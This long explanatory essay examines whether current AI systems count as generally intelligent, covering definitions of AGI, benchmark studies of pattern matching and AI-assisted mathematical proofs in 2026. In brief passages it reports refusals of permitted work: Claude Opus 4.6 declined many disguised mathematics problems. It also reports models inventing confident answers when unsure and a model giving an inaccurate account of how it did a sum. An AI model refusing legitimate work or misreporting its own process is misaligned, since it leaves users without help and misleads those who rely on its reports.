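| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

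The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where the assessed version of GPT-4 scored zero because it handled only text. The clearest gain in thinking was in reasoning about new problems, which rose from 0% to 7%.

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tasks are ones people do without noticing, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or using the format a colleague asked for earlier in the week. Both also scored zero for *retrieval precision*, which means recalling facts without inventing any. One example is a question about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

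The profile is specific enough that anyone can dispute a particular number, which makes it more useful than a slogan. The total is less useful because a system that could never form a lasting memory could still score 90%. That sounds close to AGI, but the system would have to be taught its job again every day. The 100% standard also excludes some people who clearly have general intelligence, such as a deaf professor, who would lose most of the points for hearing.

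In August 2026, the website by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so models from the past year have no official score.

### Whether models have a general factor

Psychologists have a technical meaning for general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single *general factor* usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

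He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science. He put the scores on a common scale, measured how closely each pair of benchmarks moved together, and calculated the one weighted total that explains as much of the differences between models as possible. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, this total explains:

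share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With five unrelated benchmarks, the share would be 20%. Krakauer found 90%, far more than in people, partly because newer models are better at everything. When he removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is also what the formula gives for the average correlation of 0.71 that remained.

The "fall" in his title comes from comparing models released close together. The general factor explained 92% of the differences among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes this drop, which rests on only 14 models, to developers starting to specialise. He suspects that reasoning models then added a second factor, but he had only four models from that period and says he can't confirm it statistically.

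He also reports that after he subtracted the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average doesn't support his conclusion that getting better at some things makes a model worse at others, because with five tests that count about equally, the subtraction makes the average close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. A model can be above its own overall level on some tests only by being below it on others. The pattern of which pairs are positively correlated is more informative. These pairs include competition mathematics with doctoral-level science, and school mathematics with programming.

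Even a perfect general factor wouldn't show that a model is generally intelligent. A set of pocket calculators, some better made than others, would have a strong general factor across addition, subtraction and division. The method shows whether abilities rise together from one model to another, but only for the abilities tested, and none of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything the next day.

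Dhar and colleagues found that models' scores on ARC-AGI did not closely track people's preferences between models or performance on practical tasks. They propose dropping the idea of intelligence and measuring only how widely and evenly a model performs. An average score can't show this. A model that solves every easy task and no hard ones can have the same average as one that solves a random half of both, but an employer could safely give easy work only to the first. The measure of generality they adopt gives the first model a higher score. A model that can do only the easiest tasks also scores well on it, so the measure has to be paired with a separate one for depth, as in the DeepMind levels.

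### A workable choice

The best standard for judging whether today's systems are generally intelligent is probably the list of abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues, with two changes. A high score in one ability shouldn't make up for a near-zero score in another, unless the weak ability is a sense, such as hearing, that some people also lack. The tasks should also be new to the system, as Chollet demands, so that it can't pass by having trained on them. By this standard, a generally intelligent system would handle the whole range of ordinary thinking about as well as an educated adult, including learning something new and remembering it later.

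This standard is modeled on people, so a mind very different from ours might fail it even if it were generally intelligent. The Charter's definition is better for predicting what will happen to jobs.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

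1. A generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect or better than people, since no person would qualify if it did.
2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and fairness requires the same standard for machines.
3. By that standard, the best language models do at least as well as many people whom we consider generally intelligent.
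4. So they are generally intelligent.

In the third step, they sort the evidence into levels. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the lowest as basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next as expert work such as gold-medal olympiad mathematics. The highest is revolutionary science, which few people ever achieve. They say the best models have reached the lower two. Their evidence includes a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. According to an excerpt in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

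The first step is sound, and some critics forget it, but the second is weaker than it looks. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin pointed out that when we judge a person by their answers, we also know that a human brain produced them. A large enough table of questions and ready-made answers could give the same replies with no intelligence. Knowing that we are judging a human also matters in practice, because human abilities tend to occur together. A student who passes a physics exam can almost certainly remember tomorrow what you told her today, so nobody needs to test that. A model can pass the exam without being able to do this, so a few impressive results support a much weaker conclusion about a model than about a person.

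The third step has the most serious gap, because the definition covers "almost all" cognitive tasks but the evidence is a list of difficult ones. Remembering a new fact until the following week is also a cognitive task, and nearly everyone can do it, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero on it.

Chen and colleagues anticipate several objections, with mixed success. They answer the complaint that models need far more data than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more likely to do well at a new game. They also say that intelligence doesn't require a system to set its own goals, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. This argument works for intelligence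 but less well for a system that is supposed to do almost everything people do. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related objection that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that carries other expectations.

Gary Marcus co-wrote a reply in *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the fuller version. It argues that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmarks are poor evidence of this because developers train for them. It adds that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, and that models remain unreliable, lack lasting goals and depend on people to set up and check their work.

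The point about benchmarks is well supported, at least for published tests. It applies less to new games that developers haven't seen, on which models still scored close to zero when the reply appeared.

The argument about processes is less convincing. In one of their examples, a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't imply flexible reasoning. But to show that pigeons lack flexible reasoning, researchers would have to give them harder tasks and see them fail, which is a test of behaviour. Another example is a study of how people and models rate news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin, people held back and models gave confident answers. That is also a difference in behaviour. These examples show a need for better tests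 of behaviour, but they don't show that behaviour can't settle the matter.

The authorities they cite don't support them on this point. They appeal to Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, relies entirely on tests of what a system can do.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast for the whole economy, where gains can lag well behind what a system can do.

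In a separate letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raises the simpler objection that we already know that language models produce their output by predicting tokens, so there is no need to explain it by intelligence. But an explanation at one level doesn't rule out another. A chess engine's code accounts for every move it makes, and it is still true that the engine plays chess well.

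Chen and colleagues showed that many common reasons for denying intelligence to machines would also deny it to people. Their critics were right that the evidence didn't establish that models can do almost everything people can, but the critics didn't show that a system built on statistical prediction could never do so.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

The argument spread beyond academic journals on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. He thought people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men's companies profit if people believe that it has. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant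 marketing term".

Expansión noted that Huang gave no definition. It also reported Marcus's response that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra still falls short of the usual definitions. ARC Prize, whose games Brockman had cited, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

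The consultancy Forrester did apply a definition that it had published in advance. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra meets the lowest of the firm's four stages of AGI, which requires a system to work well in a specific domain under close supervision. Publishing the definition first was good practice, but such a system is close to what most people would call narrow AI.

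| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Evidence that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not met | In October, AI agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs that OpenAI's own researchers gave them. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of multistep business tasks. |
| Google DeepMind's definition (most cognitive tasks) | Unknown | No comparison with people covers a representative range of tasks. |
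| Legg and Hutter | Unknown | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark. |
| Chollet | Unknown | With OpenAI's harness, Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people did, but this covers only games and leaves out what it learned in pretraining. |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging AGI | Met | ChatGPT had already reached this level in 2023. |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Unknown | There are no percentile rankings against skilled adults for most tasks. |
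| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unknown, but unlikely | There is no published score, and 100% would require lasting memory and accurate recall. |
| Chen and colleagues | Met by their evidence, not by their definition | Astra is stronger than the models they considered, but "almost all" tasks would include lasting memory. |
| Forrester, first stage | Met | Astra works well in some domains under supervision. |

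Astra therefore meets the least demanding definitions and fails the Charter's, and it is unclear whether it meets most of the others. The Charter's definition, which Astra fails most clearly, comes from Brockman's own company. Live Science reports that the business-task score comes from figures OpenAI published.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, doesn't change these answers. It did better at professional work and solved all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but neither result measures lasting memory or compares the model with skilled adults across most kinds of thinking.

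Astra's progress was also uneven. Live Science reports that it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in independent tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. People who get much better at mathematics don't usually get worse at customer support.

### What is a matter of words and what is a matter of fact

If two people agree on how Astra would do on every possible test but disagree about whether it is an AGI, they are disagreeing about what the term means. The same is mostly true of disputes about whether a general intelligence needs a body, must set its own goals, or must beat people rather than match them. Choosing a definition settles these questions, which no experiment can do.

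In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, responds to some people's claim that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right software around it. He argues that some of the gaps in today's systems look like gaps in skill, and that if nobody has built the software yet, we don't yet have AGI. We can choose whether our definition of AGI counts the software, but whether better software would close the gaps is a question of fact.

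The most important factual question is whether a system can keep learning on the job, which researchers call *continual learning*. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so there are three main ways for it to carry a lesson from Monday to Friday:

- **Rereading.** The harness can give the model the full record of earlier work each time. This costs more as the record grows, and models can lose track of details in very long texts.
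- **Notes.** Saved notes work well for a fact such as a client's preferred date format, but much less well for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as sensing when a client is about to complain.
- **Further training.** The developer can update the parameters with the new experience. This is closest to what happens in a person, but training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem that researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A separately trained copy for every customer would also be expensive.

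One commenter at Daily Nous compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that can prevent people from forming new memories, and argued that such deficits don't make a person unintelligent. That is a fair point about the word "intelligent". But a patient with severe amnesia usually can't hold a job without constant help, and employers will want to know whether the same is true of an AI.

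An experiment could test whether notes make up for the missing ability. A system would do 100 jobs at a company with unusual habits that no manual describes, and a supervisor would correct its mistakes. A newly hired person would do the same jobs, as would a copy of the system that loses its notes after each job. If the system makes far fewer mistakes on the hundredth job than on the first, and improves about as much as the person, notes are good enough and the missing ability no longer matters much. If it improves no more than the copy without notes, it isn't learning on the job. Astra does learn within a single game, using what it found on one level to solve the next, but that doesn't show it can learn over months of work.

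Reliability is also a question of fact, though the published numbers are easy to misread. Live Science gives two different *hallucination* rates for Astra, meaning how often it presents something false as true. OpenAI measured 4.2% in internal tests, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 51%, down from 92%. The two rates measure different things. Artificial Analysis usually takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. So 51% means that when Astra doesn't know something, it makes up an answer about half the time, not that half of everything it writes is false.

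Chen and colleagues say that hallucination doesn't rule out general intelligence, because people also have false memories and state them with confidence. That is true, but people can often say when they aren't sure. A tax adviser who is unsure about a rule can tell her client that she needs to check it, and the client can rely on the rest of her advice. If the client uses a model that guesses half the time when it is unsure, he has to check everything.

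## How to test for pattern matching

Good answers to familiar questions don't show whether a system has a working method or is relying on its resemblance to training examples. The difference should appear when a question changes in a way that weakens the resemblance but leaves the method intact. If a system only matches patterns, its accuracy should fall when:

- surface details change, such as the names and numbers in a word problem
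- a problem gets longer but needs no new idea
- the rule is one the system has never met
- a familiar cue points to the wrong answer

If a system's accuracy holds up under all of these changes, it is not just matching patterns, at least for that kind of task. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because people who use a sound method also make more mistakes on long problems and sometimes fall for trick questions.

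### Changed details

The best-known test that changes a question's details is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. They replaced the names and numbers in each question with blanks, then filled in the blanks 50 different ways.

They also wrote questions that include irrelevant remarks. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so the correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

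| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. But new names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, so this part of the evidence was weak for the best models even in 2024. The irrelevant remarks made every model less accurate.

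Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller models with new names and numbers. Fifty versions of one question are not 50 independent questions, and after allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only eight models. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder for anyone. Correcting for that removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, they could find no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

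They didn't retest the irrelevant remarks, which had caused the largest falls. Those remarks have a different weakness as a test, because school problems rarely include details that don't matter, and a child might reasonably guess that the teacher wanted the small kiwis left out. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give the questions to children, so we don't know how many would have answered 185.

Newer models do much better on tests like these. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions, and distracting material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, the school mathematics competition. For example, they reversed the letters of every word or mixed the words of two problems together.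 They explained in the prompt how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well. Open-weight models did much worse, with average falls in accuracy of up to 54%.

Harder problems can still expose the weakness. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) took problems from an olympiad-style contest for AI and renamed variables, added distractions or moved the same mathematics to a different subject. It reports examples where these changes lowered the accuracy of leading models, but the examples don't show how common such failures are.

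### Longer problems

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Two disks take three moves. The small disk goes to the middle peg, the large one to the third peg, and the small one on top of it. With three disks, the player moves the top two to the middle peg in three moves, moves the largest to the third peg, then moves the other two onto it in three more, seven in all. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^n − 1 moves. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a player who understands it can solve a larger puzzle given enough time.

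Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models from early 2025. The models had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon scored zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general way to solve such problems.

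The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It pointed out that another of Apple's puzzles, about crossing a river in a boat, has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds only three. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve those versions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the unsolvable versions. Apple later removed them, but noted that the models had mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

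Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi answers were too long to write out. At ten tokens a move, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, citing one whose output said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Apple's revised paper answers this well. The first illegal or mistaken move in an eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early would leave the list unfinished without adding wrong moves to it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also ran the puzzle with up to eight disks, and no model's answer was cut off.

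When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the general method, but programs for this puzzle are common online, so a model could have reproduced one from its training data.

A duller explanation for the collapse is that small errors add up:

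| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake at 99% accuracy per move | Chance at 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This explanation is also incomplete. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes its first mistake in an eight-disk puzzle at around move 40, it gets roughly one move in 40 wrong. At that rate it would finish a five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it almost always finished. So it must have made more mistakes per move in the longer puzzle.

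Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a way around this. Their system asked for one move at a time and gave the model only the information it needed for that move. It repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability *p* and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the correct move wins with probability:

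1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If *p* is 99% and the required lead is three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, so the system would finish without a mistake only about a third of the time. A required lead of four votes would raise that to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using fairly small models with no reasoning training.

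Their result suggests that the models Apple tested failed because they had to keep track of a long answer, not because the individual moves were too hard. But people had divided the puzzle into single moves in advance, so the result doesn't show that the models would have found that approach themselves.

In a newer experiment that separates length from difficulty, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in a row and marked only the last one. Every open-weight model they tested did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, while the leading commercial models were less affected. Much of what looks like a failure of reasoning on long problems may therefore be a failure to keep track of a long text.

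### New rules

One of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first test, shows green outlines on a black grid. In the solved examples, every black area completely enclosed by green squares turns yellow, while areas with a gap in the outline stay black. The system must then colour a new grid correctly without being told the rule, which most people see in seconds.

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. A puzzle might use one colour for shapes with one hole and a different colour for shapes with two. At least two people solved every puzzle within two attempts, but the leading models scored only a few per cent at launch. ARC Prize's verified scores then rose quickly:

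| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75.0% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98.0% | 77.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98% cost $0.52 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $30 that o3 had needed in its efficient setting a year earlier.

A system that only repeated stored answers would fail these tests, because the puzzles used for the official scores are not public. But a system that passes might have learned many typical ARC rules. Developers can train on the public puzzles and generate many more in the same style, until an unseen puzzle is a mixture of familiar parts. ARC Prize found evidence of familiarity with the test when a Gemini 3 model used the test's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not explained it.

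One way to test whether a model has grasped a rule is to ask about it in different ways. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using five kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.0% on inversion, 88.2% on editing, 78.9% on generating a grid under constraints, 71.5% on classification and 66.8% on defining the rule. Its accuracy on whole puzzles, which apparently requires success on all five tasks, was 37.6%, or 21.8% without reasoning.

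A model that can apply a rule but can't define it has a less flexible grasp of it than the headline scores suggest. Still, 37.6% sounds worse than it is, because a person who got each of the five tasks right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 59% of the time. People also often follow rules they can't state, such as the order of adjectives in English.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games without instructions, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular kind of puzzle. The results show that leading models can now work out some unfamiliar rules, and stored answers alone would be a difficult way to explain this performance.

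### Misleading cues

In February 2026, someone posted a question online asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all wrongly recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes one answer that suggested driving only for someone with mobility problems.

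*BrainBench* (2026) found that models averaged 40% on brainteasers with hidden physical requirements of this kind. It argues that walking is the right answer to most questions about short distances, and that models follow this pattern even though they have the information that a car must be at the car wash.

However, a model might answer "drive" just because it favours driving, without taking the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, therefore used pairs of questions. Someone who wants to wash a car has to drive to the car wash, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk. A model that takes into account whether the car is needed should answer "drive" to the first question and "walk" to the second.

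Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, whose two versions differ only slightly. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. They measured how often each model chose the more demanding action, such as driving, when it was necessary and when it wasn't. The model's *selectivity* is the first rate minus the second. It is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for a model that ignores the requirement, including one that always answers "drive".

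| | Chose the demanding action when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test, which includes only the questions where the requirement applies. The pairs show that part of this score came from caution. But the best models were close to the human raters overall, so the study doesn't support the view that models simply follow keywords.

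Questions like the original one were harder. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose the right action only 47% of the time. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking. Distance should have made no difference, because driving is always correct. But six of the models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made the models somewhat more inclined to drive than they were for a trip to a coffee shop, but distance still had a large effect, which clearly shows a familiar cue competing with a correct inference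 in the same answer.

The human score is probably higher than it would be on a fresh set of questions, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. The test made models choose between two options, while in ordinary use a model could explain what its answer depends on.

### Looking inside the models

A model's behaviour alone may not show how it reached its answer, so some researchers examine what the model has learned or the calculations it does while it works.

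In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets to test whether it would learn Newton's law of gravity. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately. The researchers then gave it a small amount of information about the forces and examined how it predicted the rest. If it had already learned Newton's law, it should have needed little help with this task.

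When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions, they got a nonsensical one that was nothing like Newton's law. They also found that models that do better on this kind of test adapt better to new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, has by contrast found models working through intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model worked out the state first and used it to find the capital, rather than relying only on a stored link between Dallas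 and Austin. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues also reported intermediate steps inside a model.

The same model added 36 and 59 by an unusual method. One part of its calculation estimated the total, while another found the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model produced a description of carrying the one, as people learn at school. That explanation was wrong, but the method it had used would also work for other sums.

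Both results can be true because training rewards accurate predictions, however the model makes them. The shape of an orbit is enough to predict a planet's next position, as Johannes Kepler showed decades before Newton explained the forces, so the orbit model could predict well without learning the forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, argues that the assumptions built into a model's design affect whether it learns the shape or the forces. With state capitals, one step that finds the state and another that finds its capital work for every city, which is more efficient than storing each answer separately.

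A single model can therefore have a general method for one task and a shortcut for another. It can also combine the two, as in the addition example, where the last digit came from something like a memorised table. The Texas experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models *only* match patterns, but it doesn't show that models usually reason as that one did. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

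### How the tests mislead

Without a human comparison, a model's failures look more revealing than they are. Apple did not ask people to write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and many people who understand the puzzle would probably fail. The car-wash study did include human raters, who chose the demanding action unnecessarily 10% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12% is therefore unremarkable, but GPT-5.4's 31% is about three times the human rate.

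The format of a prompt can cause failures that have little to do with reasoning. When Golikov and colleagues disguised the AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to attempt many of them. The refusals make the model less useful, but they don't show that it couldn't do the mathematics. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that one set of instructions produced the right answer to the car-wash question every time in a 10-line prompt, but at most 30% of the time inside a 60-line one.

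The marking can also go wrong. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark some of the answers and told it about the hidden requirement. GPT-5.4 then applied the requirement even to questions that didn't have it, and rejected 95 of 96 correct answers. With neutral instructions, it marked all of the answers correctly.

A test also becomes less informative once it is famous. Thousands of people have discussed the car-wash question online, so a model released next year may get it right because its training data included the answer.

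The last problem is that people can change their claim after seeing the result. Suppose a critic says that solving ARC-AGI-1 would require real reasoning, then decides when models reach 98% that the puzzles never required it. No result could prove that critic wrong. The critic can reasonably introduce a harder test, but should also accept that the old claim failed. Defenders of AI do the same thing when they replace a task that a model failed with one it can do. Lawsen's request for a program was a fair experiment, but a correct program doesn't show that the model could have carried out the moves itself.

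### Judging the next paper

A reader can check most new claims about pattern matching without running any experiments:

1. Decide what result would count against the claim before looking at the results.
2. Check whether the altered questions are really no harder for someone with the right method. Human scores on the same questions are the best evidence.
3. Look for pairs of questions that require opposite answers, so that a model can't do well by always making the safe choice.
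4. Read some of the wrong answers. Refusals, unfinished answers and marking errors should be counted separately from bad reasoning.
5. Find out which models the researchers tested and whether the questions were public before those models were trained.
6. Look at the results for the best model as well as the average, and check whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.
7. Apply the conclusion only to the kinds of task in the test. A model that fails at the car wash may still have a sound method for algebra.

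## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

An open mathematical problem is a good test for pattern matching because a model can't have copied the unknown answer from its training data. At the end of 2025, AI systems were solving minor open problems. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried and failed to prove since 1859.

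### From known answers to open problems

Progress appeared first on exam-style tests. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath collection, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The score measures problem-solving skill rather than mathematical discovery, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

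The early solutions to open problems were easy to discount. In late 2025, a system from Harmonic proved a version of problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website tracking the list, said that the solution was fairly easy and might have been in the training data, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025). Erdős had also left out a condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem, and the system proved the version without it, which follows from a known theorem. The mathematician Terence Tao called such problems the lowest-hanging fruit, though he thought the solutions showed that AI had reached the threshold of original research.

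AI began solving harder problems in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a well-known conjecture by Erdős about points exactly one unit apart, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and several independent mathematicians verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

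In September, OpenAI said its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. The original problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In OpenAI's version, an outside force acts on the fluid, and some mathematicians doubt that this meets the terms of the problem. Others claim that OpenAI relied more on earlier work by people than it acknowledged. Mathematicians have also not verified the solution as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

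On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. OpenAI says its models began producing mathematics of this kind at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Many manuscripts came with computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), considered a few of the results important but complained that most of the papers were so long and technical that they "seem pretty useless", and there aren't enough experts to read them.

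Strassler also points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a counterexample, and that establishing a counterexample is much easier than proving none exists. A lucky search might find the one example needed to disprove a conjecture, but proving the Riemann hypothesis required an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any limit. Below a trillion, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Counting primes can't show how far off the formula might be for much larger numbers.

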